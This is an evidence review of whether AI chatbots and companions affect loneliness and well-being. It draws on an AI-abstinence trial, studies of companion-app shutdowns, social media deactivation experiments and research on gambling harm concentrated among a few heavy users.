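Two weeks after the trial ended, when everyone could use AI again, the group assigned to 14 days without AI was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 SD. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect had grown. Only 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the control group answered this last survey. If the people who stopped answering differed between the groups, the comparison could be misleading, even after the researchers' statistical adjustment.

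Why the benefit would last is also unclear. The 14-day group reported still using AI 0.43 SD less than the control group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, actual use didn't differ significantly between the groups. The records may have been too variable to show a real difference, or people may have cut down on other AI products. People who had just been paid to quit may also have overstated how much they had changed. If so, they may have overstated the improvement in their loneliness too.

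### What paid volunteers can show

The trial left out anyone who wanted more than $40 a week to give up AI, probably including many people who depend on it for work and some who are deeply attached to it. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night might become much lonelier without it, or might benefit more than anyone from quitting. We can't tell which from the trial's average, because it covers only people willing to quit for $40 a week or less.

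The volunteers also knew they would get AI back in two weeks, so they didn't face losing it permanently. Many may have expected the break to do them good. Giving the control group one day off was meant to reduce this problem, since both groups then experienced quitting, but people may expect more benefit from 14 days because it is a much bigger commitment.

The researchers had planned for an effect of at least 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one they found. When a trial is small for the effect it detects, the estimate tends to be too high, so the true effect on loneliness could be well below 0.10 SD. OpenAI funded the participants' compensation through a research grant but had no role in the design or the decision to publish.

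These limits matter less for ordinary ChatGPT users than for people with AI companions. Most people who use AI use it for practical tasks, and many would probably accept a modest sum to stop for two weeks. For them, the trial is decent evidence that AI displaces a little human contact. An experiment reported by Fortune (2026) provides some support. People assigned to use a chatbot ended up lonelier than the control group, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

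### Losing a companion

Other people lose an AI without choosing to. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or withdrew an AI that people had relationships with. In 11 of them, the service, character or model disappeared. In the rest, companies made changes such as limiting what people could talk about, capping their messages or changing the underlying model. Safety or legal concerns were part of the reason in half the cases.

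Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 without warning. The characters were still there, but De Freitas and colleagues found that some users felt their companion was no longer the same, mourned it and suffered worse mental health. In August 2025, OpenAI removed access to GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, and many users protested that they had lost a friend. When a smaller app called Soulmate shut down, many of the 58 users who responded to a researcher described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

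To measure reactions more widely, Do and colleagues analyzed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of the 30 events, from 90 days before each to 14 days after. They used other forums, including one about films and one about mental health, to account for changes unrelated to AI.

After a typical event, the odds that a post showed signs of anxiety rose by 10%, of stress by 6% and of suicidal thinking by 11.5%. If 2 posts in 100 had shown signs of suicidal thinking before the event, about 2.2 in 100 would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thinking is uncertain, with a range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The rise in stress shrank by about 0.4 percentage points a day, so stress would return to normal after 15 days if the trend continued.

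Reactions were worse when the change took away something that sustained the relationship. Compared with other events, these changes raised the odds of suicidal expression by a further 46% and of loneliness by a further 35%. Practical help, such as a refund or a way to save old conversations, also seemed to matter. Where companies offered none, the odds of posts expressing loneliness rose by 49% more than where they did, but that difference shrank quickly and would have disappeared in about ten days.

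These figures describe forums rather than users as a whole, because a shutdown brings upset users to a forum, while those who don't mind have little reason to post. The researchers also included most events only if news reports or company statements documented a bad reaction, which makes the average look worse than it would for all product changes. A 14-day window can show a shock, but it is too short to show whether anyone was still suffering three months later.

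### What grief is evidence of

When thousands of people mourn a chatbot, it may have been good for them, since people grieve for things they value, or it may have made them dependent. Grief alone isn't enough to tell which, because smokers are also miserable when they run out of cigarettes, and few people would take that as proof that smoking was improving their lives.

Distress in the first week isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The table gives invented life-satisfaction scores for three people who lose a companion app, assuming that after six months each person's score has settled where it would have been if they had never used the app.

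| Effect of the app | With the app | One week after losing it | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Harm | 6.0 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Good and harm that cancel out | 6.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

All three lose 1.5 points in the first week. Only the later scores show that the first person was better off with the app and the second was better off without it. The third benefited from the app but also became dependent on it, which canceled out the benefit. For example, a man whose companion calms him down every night might also have stopped learning to calm himself.

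Even six months of data could mislead, because people adapt to losing things that were good for them. In the German survey, widows' life satisfaction largely recovered within a few years, which doesn't mean their marriages were worthless. A user who recovers from losing a companion may also have lost something valuable. Continued longing doesn't prove the companion was valuable either, since Robinson and Berridge's work on addiction suggests that wanting can outlast liking by years. It would help to ask people, once the shock has passed, whether they would take the companion back and what it used to do for them. If someone answers that she had nobody else to talk to at night, that is a benefit researchers could look for.

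Some of the grief comes from how the company handled the change. A person whose companion disappears without warning has no chance to say goodbye. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive AI conversation reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those who were more attached.

The effect of losing a companion would also depend on how easily it can be replaced. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked to a plain new chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, they had begun to see it in much the same way as their own companion. If the same were true of people who had lost a companion, some might recover by finding another. But these participants still had their own companions, and someone mourning a particular character may not want a substitute.

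### Who gains and who loses

An average effect close to zero can hide benefits to some people and harm to others. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), social network size and problematic use helped predict it. This is consistent with chatbots having little effect on loneliness, but also with chatbots helping some users and harming others.

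*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a person is already in. Yuan and colleagues' interviews include examples of companion use going well and badly. One man used a fictional character to rehearse a conversation with a friend he had run out of things to say to. Another user's companion suggested reaching out to people, "but then there was no one with me," the user said.

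*How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, a September 2026 paper by Zhang Qiyang and colleagues at universities in Singapore, bases an argument about society on this difference. As summarized in SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), the paper argues that people with plenty of friends can use a companion for practice, while isolated people may use it as a replacement, which leaves those who most need human support the most exposed to harm. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether companions are good or bad on average.

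The argument could be right in two ways. If a companion raised a well-connected person's life satisfaction by 0.3 points and an isolated person's by 0.1, the gap between them would grow, but both would be better off. If it raised the first person's by 0.3 and lowered the second's by 0.2, the isolated person, who started with less, would end up worse off. Only the second case is a good reason to keep isolated people away from companions, while the first is more a reason to improve the product for them.

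The best evidence for the second case is the *Nature Human Behaviour* survey, where heavy use was associated with lower well-being among people with small social networks. But isolated people who are having an especially bad year may use chatbots most, which would produce the same result. There is also reason to expect the opposite, since someone who spends every evening alone has little human contact for a chatbot to displace. Comfort from an AI could still make such a person less likely to look for company.

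Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a study of severely lonely students in China that points towards a benefit. Students who used Replika became less lonely than those who received standard psychological support, and the researchers found improvements after one, three and five months. The Replika users' social anxiety also fell, which doesn't fit the idea that the chatbot was replacing people. But students live among potential friends, so the result may not carry over to isolated adults. To test the inequality argument properly, researchers would have to randomly assign AI companions to both isolated and well-connected people and check months later whether the effects differed.

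## What does social media research show about lasting effects?

Companion AI is too new for anyone to have followed large randomized groups of its users for years. Social media is the closest older product, since people use both partly for company and companies tune both with quick signals such as clicks and time spent. Most social media experiments have also lasted only weeks, but some are large enough to detect effects that the AI trials would miss. One study of a whole generation of students covers more than two years.

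### A month without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. A later experiment of the same kind took people off AI for two weeks. The Facebook study recruited through ads that reached 1.9 million users, of whom 2,897 entered the trial. The main analysis covered people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 to give it up for the month.

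People who quit spent less time online and more time watching TV alone and socializing with family and friends. They knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, with larger gains among people who had felt worse at the start.

After the payments stopped, people who had been paid to give up Facebook still used it much less than the control group did. They also asked for less money to give it up again.

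People who were paid to leave social media felt slightly better, which is hard to reconcile with measuring a product's value by what people would need to be paid to give it up. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites estimates that, by this measure, a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of benefit a year beyond what they pay for it.

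Some of the gap is probably real value that questions about well-being miss, such as keeping up with the news. Some of it may be a mistake, since people asked for less money to stay off Facebook after trying a month without it. But they could also have asked for less because they had lost the habit, in which case both amounts may have been right about what Facebook was worth to them at the time.

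### Why the control group quit too

Five years later, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reported two much larger trials run with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta couldn't block publication. The trials covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week.

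The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest, who formed the control group, got $25 to stay off for only the first week.

The one-week break served the same purpose as the control group's single day off in the later AI trial. Everyone deactivated an account and saw themselves as part of a study about quitting. The break also gave the two groups more similar reasons to stay in the study.

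This design measures only the effect of five extra weeks off the platform, rather than all six, because the control group also took a week off. That week probably didn't affect the comparison much, since the final survey asked how people had felt over the previous four weeks, and the control group had been back for at least a week before that period began. A bigger problem is that the survey stayed open for two weeks after everyone's accounts came back, so someone in the six-week group who answered on the last day was describing two weeks off the platform and two weeks back on it.

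The survey asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious. On a combined score, people who gave up Facebook did better than the control group by 0.060 SD, and people who gave up Instagram by 0.041 SD. That is roughly equivalent to 4 people in 100 changing their answer from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". In a review of 419 trials, the average psychological treatment had an effect several times larger, at 0.27 SD.

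The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result passes the usual significance test on its own, but not after the researchers correct for the 61 outcomes they tested, most of them political. Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram (0.111 SD), while people over 35 gained more from leaving Facebook than younger people did. The researchers hadn't planned these group comparisons in advance, so the findings need to be replicated.

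The election might explain some of the benefit, because the control group's mood worsened as election day approached. But people who followed politics closely didn't gain significantly more than others, and the researchers found no sign that political content was responsible.

### Where the time went

About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track their phones. In this group, people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram moved essentially all of their Instagram time to other apps. The 2020 trial found a larger shift to offline activities, but it relied on self-reported time use.

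The Instagram trial mostly compared Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing. If young women did feel better, the cause was probably something about Instagram itself, since they weren't spending noticeably more time offline. A product can affect well-being in ways other than displacing offline activities. A trial that takes away a companion app could be just as ambiguous if people spend their evenings with ChatGPT instead.

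Allcott and colleagues also calculated what they would have concluded from the same participants without an experiment. They compared heavy users with light users, and they checked whether changes in each person's use over time went with changes in mood. Both methods erred in unpredictable directions, sometimes making a harm look like a benefit or the reverse.

This weakens much of the evidence on long-term AI use. The year-long surveys of chatbot users rely on methods of this kind, and their estimates are about the same size as the errors these methods can produce. The surveys may still be right about AI, but a link of a few hundredths of an SD isn't convincing by itself.

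### Five reviews and several answers

In many smaller trials, researchers have asked people to cut down on social media or give it up. Meta-analyses, which average the results of these trials, have led to conflicting conclusions.

In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 social media experiments and found an effect on mental health that he couldn't distinguish from zero. *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* (Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed his data without seven studies that hadn't asked anyone to cut down on social media, and found that breaks shorter than a week left people worse off while longer ones helped.

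*The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu et al., 2025) included only trials in which people gave up social media completely, and found no significant benefit. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter et al., 2025) also included trials in which people only cut down, and found a significant benefit. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026, also found a benefit.

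The table gives their estimates in SDs, with positive numbers meaning that people did better with less social media.

| Review | What it pooled | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 studies | 0.09 (range −0.02 to 0.20) |
| Thrul and colleagues | 20 of Ferguson's studies | −0.18 for under a week, 0.16 for a week or more |
| Lemahieu and colleagues | 10 studies, 4,674 people | Nothing significant for good mood, bad mood or life satisfaction |
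| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles, 5,544 people | 0.17 (range 0.08 to 0.27) |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 studies, 7,160 people | 0.22 for depression, 0.19 for anxiety, 0.36 for well-being |

The disagreement is smaller than it appears in the headlines. Ferguson's range runs up to 0.20, so his data are compatible with both the average that Burnell and colleagues found and no effect at all. He went further in a since-deleted tweet, declaring that cutting social media time had "NO impact on mental health". His analysis can't support that, because his range includes an effect three times as large as the one in the 2025 Facebook trial.

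The most interesting explanation for the rest of the disagreement is the length of the breaks. If the first few days without social media are unpleasant and the benefits come later, a review that mixes one-day breaks with three-week breaks will average the two effects and find very little. A short test would also make a break look harmful when its later effect is beneficial.

But Thrul and colleagues compared different trials, and trials of different lengths also differ in whom they recruit and what they measure. Other reviews don't consistently support their finding. Lemahieu and colleagues found no relationship between the length of a break and its benefit in trials that ran from one day to nearly a month, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*. Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern either. In the 2026 preprint, longer breaks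 reduced depression more.

A better test is to randomize the length of the break within one trial. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes an experiment that did this with breaks of one, two, three or four weeks, and none affected daily well-being or loneliness. Another trial limited people to ten minutes a day for nine weeks and found no effect on well-being. Length may still matter, but the case is weak for the ideal break of about three weeks that Thrul and colleagues tentatively suggest. Most of the trials in the reviews ended within three weeks, so the reviews provide little evidence about effects at six months.

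The choice of outcome could also matter. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who argue that social media has damaged teenagers' mental health, complain that Ferguson averaged depression with outcomes such as loneliness and self-esteem. In *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, a guest post on their site, David Stein kept only the 11 studies that measured depression or anxiety, and the average effect rose to 0.26 SD. But all 11 studies lasted at least a week, so their length could explain some or all of the increase. Stein also had to use Ferguson's score for each study, which blended different outcomes, and he calls the result very weak evidence about mental health.

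There are other reasons to doubt that which outcomes were measured explains much. Burnell and colleagues found nearly the same benefit for positive measures as for negative ones. In the 2025 Facebook trial, happiness improved more (0.064 SD) than depression (0.039) or anxiety (0.028), the opposite of what we would expect from Haidt and Rausch's argument.

On the choice of studies, Stein's best example is an experiment that compared 30 minutes of social media with 30 minutes of sitting alone in a room doing nothing. Ferguson counted it as strong evidence that social media is good for people. When Stein replaced this one experiment's result with an estimate of how people's mood changed while they used social media, Ferguson's average became statistically significant, though only just (0.106, with a range from 0.002 to 0.210). Chatbot trials also show the largest benefits when the comparison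 group gets nothing.

Stein's corrections all move the result in the direction Haidt and Rausch favor, and Ferguson has accepted only some of their criticisms. Correcting just one of the 27 studies changes the conclusion, so neither the original conclusion nor the corrected one is secure.

The pooled trials are also small, with fewer than 250 people each on average. The two Meta trials had 31,282 people in their final surveys, more than four times as many as the largest of these reviews. The 2026 preprint couldn't have included them because it required a control group that used social media freely. That requirement excluded the trials that did most to stop people's expectations from affecting the results.

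Expectations may be one reason the smaller trials found larger effects. Another is that small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. The participants also differed, since those in Burnell and colleagues' review were 23 on average and mostly women, and young women were the group who gained most from leaving Instagram. A few weeks with less social media probably improves the average user's well-being by 0.05 to 0.2 SD, with the lower end more likely for adults in general.

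The preprint goes much further, calculating that a short-term reduction in social media use worldwide could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. This calculation applies results from trials that lasted a few weeks, mostly with people of college age, to billions of other people.

### When Facebook came to campus

None of these trials can show what happens when everyone around a person starts using a product. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied this in *Social Media and Mental Health* by matching the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when it opened to the public.

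Their method compares changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students at a college that gets Facebook go from 20 to 24 on a scale of poor mental health, while students at a college still waiting for it go from 18 to 20. The estimated effect is:

(24 − 20) − (20 − 18) = 2 points

The subtraction removes any permanent difference between the two colleges and anything that affected all students equally, such as a recession. It gives the right answer only if both colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

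Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, according to this comparison. The researchers put that at about 22% of the effect of losing a job, or a rise in depression from 25 to 27 in every 100 students. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits put them at higher risk. It was also larger for those living off campus or outside fraternities and sororities, who had more reason to feel left out seeing other people's social lives.

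The most important result about adaptation is that the harm seemed to grow with time. Braghieri and colleagues could follow exposure for up to two and a half years, and found no sign that students were getting used to it. They add that users might learn to protect themselves over a longer period.

Someone who quits Facebook may miss parties that her friends still arrange there. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* makes a similar point about workplaces, teams and volunteer groups that expect their members to be online. A deactivation trial measures the benefit of quitting minus the harm of being left out. It misses any effect that her friends' use has on her whether or not she has an account. When Facebook reached a whole college, the survey picked up all of these effects together, including those on students who never joined.

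The study has a weak point, though. Facebook reached elite universities first and community colleges last. Dean Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that students in the first group had worse mental health before Facebook arrived, by about as much as the effect the study reports. Such a large initial difference makes it less safe to assume that the two groups would have changed in parallel without Facebook.

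When the researchers left out the first group of colleges, the estimate fell to 0.059 SD and was no longer significant. They replied to Eckles that students at those colleges had used Facebook the longest and included more people at high risk, so leaving them out could make the effect look too small. That reply is fair if the estimate is sound, but Eckles questions whether it is. A separate analysis compares students at the same college who had access to Facebook there for different lengths of time, which avoids this problem but has others.

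Eckles, who used to work for Facebook, still considers the general approach promising because it takes account of friends' use. The product studied was also very different from today's. It had no news feed, and people mostly used it to look at the profiles of others at their own college.

### Using more than one intended

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much social media use people would rather avoid. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones that tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Then they tested two separate treatments.

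The first tested whether using these apps is habit-forming. For three weeks, some people earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, and they cut 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Cutting back had made it easier to use less later, and this effect was fading but hadn't disappeared six weeks after the payments ended.

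The second treatment tested for self-control. Some people could set daily time limits, which in most cases they couldn't immediately override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. People were also willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks, which makes little sense unless they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

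The researchers then combined the two results in a mathematical model. Overuse today strengthens the habit and increases use tomorrow, so a permanent cure for self-control problems would eventually reduce use by more than 22 minutes a day. Using the model, they estimate a reduction of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. That estimate depends on assumptions about how fast habits fade and how demand responds to them, so the 22-minute result is firmer. The researchers had also guided people through setting limits that matched their own goals, and they suspect that a button in a settings menu would have reduced use less.

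The effect varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

People can use a product too much and still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs the average person $4.62 every three weeks, or about $80 a year. That comes to $20 billion across all American users, well below the estimated benefits of even one large platform. In their experiment, people paid to cut down improved by 0.09 SD on a broad measure of well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness and life satisfaction didn't change significantly.

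Allcott and colleagues suggest separating addictive features from engaging ones by asking whether people would choose them in advance. Both increase the time people spend, but people want to limit their future use of addictive features and are glad to have more of the engaging ones. A companion character that begs its user to stay would probably fail this test, while one that remembers the name of the user's sister might pass.

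### Paying for everyone to leave

Self-control can't fully explain why people stay on platforms that do little for their well-being. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under different conditions. They told the students that a mass deactivation would go ahead if enough people at their university signed up, so the answers could have real consequences. The table gives the average answers from people who used the platform.

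| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need $59 | Would need $47 |
| The student, when the other participants are also being paid to leave | Would need $40 | Would need $36 |
| Everyone taking part, as a single choice | Would pay $28 | Would pay $10 |

The platforms look valuable in the first row, but in the last row the average user would pay to be rid of them. By this measure, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. They kept using it because being the only person without it would be even worse, and many of them mentioned the fear of missing out. The researchers call this a trap. People could be caught in it even if they had perfect self-control and knew exactly how they would feel.

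One objection is that students may dislike technology companies or disapprove of how other people spend their time. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the exercise with map apps, and people still wanted those to exist. This makes a general dislike of phones or a quirk in the questions less likely to explain the results. It's weaker evidence against disapproval, because few people mind if their friends use a map. Students also thought there was only about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation would happen, though those who thought it more likely were more willing to pay for it. The published version of the study (2025) reaches the same overall conclusion.

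This helps explain why people want so much money to leave Facebook for a month and then feel a little better without it. Part of that money compensates them for leaving while everyone else stays. Their price is a reasonable estimate of what one person would lose by quitting alone, but it is a poor way to judge whether people are better off because the product exists.

### Companions without a crowd

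The social media results suggest that AI's average effects over a few weeks are likely to be small, but a small average can include people who lose nearly two hours a day to overuse. Habits can also outlast the payments that changed them, so a trial that stops measuring on the last day will miss part of the effect.

The trap is harder to apply to companion apps. A Replika character is just as useful to someone whose friends don't have one, and giving it up doesn't mean missing invitations. People are therefore less likely to keep using a companion app only because everyone else does. For the same reason, the price someone demands to give up a companion should be a better guide to its value than the price of leaving Instagram, although habit and poor forecasting can still inflate it. Envy of other students' parties, the most likely cause of harm in the Facebook study, also has no obvious equivalent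 in a private conversation with a chatbot.

Companion AI could still affect people who don't use it. In the trial that took AI away for two weeks, some people went back to calling relatives for recipes, but the researchers didn't survey the relatives about these extra calls. If most of someone's friends began taking their troubles to a chatbot, that person would have fewer conversations even if they didn't use one, and might then turn to a chatbot for lack of anyone else to talk to. None of these studies measured such an effect. A trial that randomizes individuals would largely miss it, because the participants' friends would go on using AI as before. To find it, researchers would need a staggered rollout more like Facebook's, with companion AI reaching some colleges or towns before others.

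## What does gambling show about harm that averages miss?

Sports betting in the United States has had a staggered rollout of this kind. The Supreme Court allowed states to legalize it in 2018, and more than thirty have since done so at different times, so economists can compare states that have it with states that don't yet. Gambling also shows up in people's bank accounts, which lets researchers follow its effects for years without asking players how much they enjoy it. They have found severe harm concentrated among a small share of players, often too small to change the average much.

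### How the games keep people playing

In the 1950s the psychologist B. F. Skinner found that pigeons peck fast and persistently at a key that delivers food after an unpredictable number of pecks, and he likened them to gamblers. When the food comes after a fixed number of pecks, pigeons tend to pause after eating. A slot machine also rewards players unpredictably, with the same small chance of a prize on every spin, so they have no natural point at which to stop.

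Gamblers tend to lose more money per hour when they bet faster. If a game keeps 5% of stakes on average, someone who bets £1 every ten seconds can expect to lose £18 an hour, and someone who bets £1 every 2.5 seconds, £72. In an online roulette experiment that Philip Newall and colleagues published in 2022, people bet less money in total when the game made them wait longer between spins.

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. In a 2009 study by Luke Clark and colleagues, people playing a simplified slot machine found near misses less pleasant than ordinary losses but reported a stronger desire to keep playing after them, at least when they had chosen the winning symbol themselves. This is an unusually clear case of wanting without liking. That desire may not change what people do, though. In experiments published in 2020, Jeffrey Pisklak and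 colleagues varied how often near misses came up, and neither pigeons nor people kept playing longer as a result.

Many machines also present losses as wins. Someone who stakes $1 across 20 lines and gets 30 cents back has lost 70 cents, but the machine responds with the lights and music of a win. In 2010, Mike Dixon and colleagues reported that novice players sweated about as much after these losses as after real wins.

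These experiments were short, so they can show that a feature excites people or makes them bet more in one session, but not that it leaves them in debt two years later.

### What a bank could see

Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues (2021), in *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes*, looked for lasting harm in the anonymous records of Lloyds, Britain's largest retail bank. They examined how 31 outcomes, from missed loan payments to death, varied with how much customers gambled. Their largest sample had 6.5 million people.

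Of about 102,000 customers who were active throughout 2018, 43% made at least one electronic payment to a gambling company. The median gambler spent £125 over the year, but the mean was £1,345, so the lower-spending half accounted for less than 5% of the money. The top tenth spent more than £1,800 each and must have accounted for at least 40% of the total. The top 1% gambled more than 58% of their income.

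Michigan Public's *When legal sports betting surges, so do Americans' financial problems* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that one online gambling company made 70% of its profits from less than 1% of its users.

High spending isn't always harmful, since a rich person can lose £10,000 without missing it. The bank figures also leave out cash and count every payment to a gambling company in full, so money that someone wins, withdraws and bets again counts twice. *Gambling among indebted individuals* (Marionneau, Lahtinen and Nikkinen, 2023) uses Finnish bank records that show winnings as well as deposits, but only for people applying to consolidate their debts, who aren't typical gamblers.

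Muggleton and colleagues measured gambling as a share of each person's spending or income to account for differences in wealth. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the chance of having a payday loan the next month was 1.47% instead of 0.97%, and the chance of missing a mortgage payment nearly doubled. Heavier gamblers also spent less on social activities and made more payments between 1 and 5 in the morning, which the researchers took as a sign of lost sleep.

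For the rarer outcomes, they took people who were customers in 2013 and followed them for five years or more. Among 44-year-old women who didn't gamble, they estimated that 50 in 10,000 died within five years. Among those who gambled 30% of their money, the figure was 69 in 10,000.

The study can't show that gambling caused these deaths, or even the missed mortgage payments. The researchers adjusted the death rates only for age and sex, and depression or heavy drinking could make someone both gamble more and die earlier. Measuring gambling first and the outcome later helps a little, but people who gamble heavily this month usually gambled heavily last month too, so their troubles may have started before the records began.

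The records are stronger evidence about how gambling changes over time. They show that some people become heavy gamblers within months and that few stop as quickly. The researchers followed another 101,000 customers from 2012 to 2018 and identified 2,168 who spent more than 10% of their money on gambling in the spring of 2015. About half of this group had already been gambling heavily three years earlier, but 6.9% hadn't been gambling at all six months before that spring. Six months after it, 4.6% had stopped.

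### An average that looks harmless

Suppose 1,000 people use a product for a year, and it makes life slightly better for 95% of them and much worse for the other 5%. The table gives invented figures for the change in life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, compared with life without the product.

| Group | People | Change per person | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain | 950 | +0.1 | +95 |
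| Heavy loss | 50 | −1.5 | −75 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | +0.02 | +20 |

The average user gains 0.02 points, too little to notice, but the 50 who lose drop by about twice as much as German men do in their first year of unemployment. A trial might compare these 1,000 people with 1,000 non-users. If scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, chance alone would often move the estimated difference by 0.1 points in either direction, so the researchers would probably report no effect.

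In general:

average effect = p × (effect on the harmed) + (1 − p) × (effect on everyone else)

where p is the share of people harmed. The same average can come from very different combinations, including one in which nobody gains or loses anything.

Someone who simply adds up well-being would approve of this product, since the total is positive. Others would say that 950 barely noticeable gains can't justify 50 ruined years, but they could only make that objection if they knew about the 50. Finding those people is hard even with everyone's scores, because many people's life satisfaction falls in any given year for other reasons. A record of something that rarely happens by chance, such as a loan going unpaid for three months, makes them easier to find.

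### Legal betting and unpaid bills

*Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026) compared credit reports in counties where mobile betting had become legal with those in counties at least 60 miles from any legal state. Before legalization, 10.7% of people had an account at least 90 days overdue. Legalization raised that share by 0.3 percentage points, which looks small.

But only about 3.1% of people took up betting as a result. If all the extra missed payments were theirs, the increase among them was:

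0.3 ÷ 0.031 ≈ 10 percentage points

That would roughly double their risk of falling behind. The calculation works backwards from the average, assuming that legalization had no effect on everyone else. Goss and Mangrum didn't observe the bettors' own credit reports, so the 10-point increase is an inference. If legalization also led existing gamblers to bet more, or left bettors' spouses with unpaid bills, the increase per new bettor would be smaller.

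The results for neighboring counties are a reason for caution. In counties where betting was illegal but a legal state was less than 15 miles away, spending on betting rose 14% as much as in legal counties. Yet overdue debt rose by nearly 0.2 points, about two-thirds as much as in legal counties. If the number of new bettors was also 14% as large, the same calculation would give an increase of more than 40 points per bettor, which is hard to believe. People who drive across a border to bet may be unusually committed gamblers, but something else could also have pushed up debt in those regions.

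The harm seems to build over time. *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, found that the increase in overdue debt in counties with legal sports betting passed half a percentage point after three years. People can get used to being in debt, but the interest keeps adding up, so a study that ended after a few months would have missed most of the harm.

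In *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio used credit reports on about 7 million Americans. They found that legal sports betting of any kind lowered average credit scores by 0.7 points, but adding online betting in states that already had betting shops lowered them by about 12 points. This suggests that the ease of betting on a phone causes much of the harm.

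But the 12-point figure may be too high. If only about 3% of people took up betting, each of them would have had to lose nearly 400 points on a scale from 300 to 850. Perhaps more people bet than Goss and Mangrum's spending data show, or credit scores were already following a different trend in the states that added online betting. The bankruptcy estimates also changed between versions of the paper. Michigan Public reports a 10% increase from online betting, while Daily Citizen's *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests* reports about 25%. Even the larger increase amounts to one extra bankruptcy per 10,000 consumers, far too few for a survey of a few thousand people to detect.

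Legal online betting also appears to reduce savings. In *Gambling Away Stability*, Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024) studied households' investment, spending and debt as states legalized it. According to Fortune, a later version found that households bet $1,100 more a year and that their net investment fell by nearly 14%.

The economist Michael Mandel disputes these results. He argues that the early studies covered the pandemic, when savings rates jumped to nearly 25% and then fell to 2.5%, according to InGame, a gambling trade publication. But the pandemic reached every state, so it would bias the comparison only if it affected household finances differently in the states that legalized early.

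Mandel also thinks sports betting mostly replaces other gambling, because fewer people bought lottery tickets or went to casinos in 2024 than in 2018. But those are counts of people, not of the money they spent. Semafor describes a study of more than 180,000 households' transactions, in which sports betting added to other gambling and reduced savings.

Problem gambling may have risen too. The journalist Kevin Hardy reports that a study led by a Southern Methodist University professor found an increase in states that introduced online casino gambling alongside online sports betting, so sports betting may not have caused all of the increase. Together, the studies make it likely that legal online betting caused serious financial trouble for a small share of Americans, but the number of people and the severity of their trouble remain uncertain.

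### Who counts as a problem gambler

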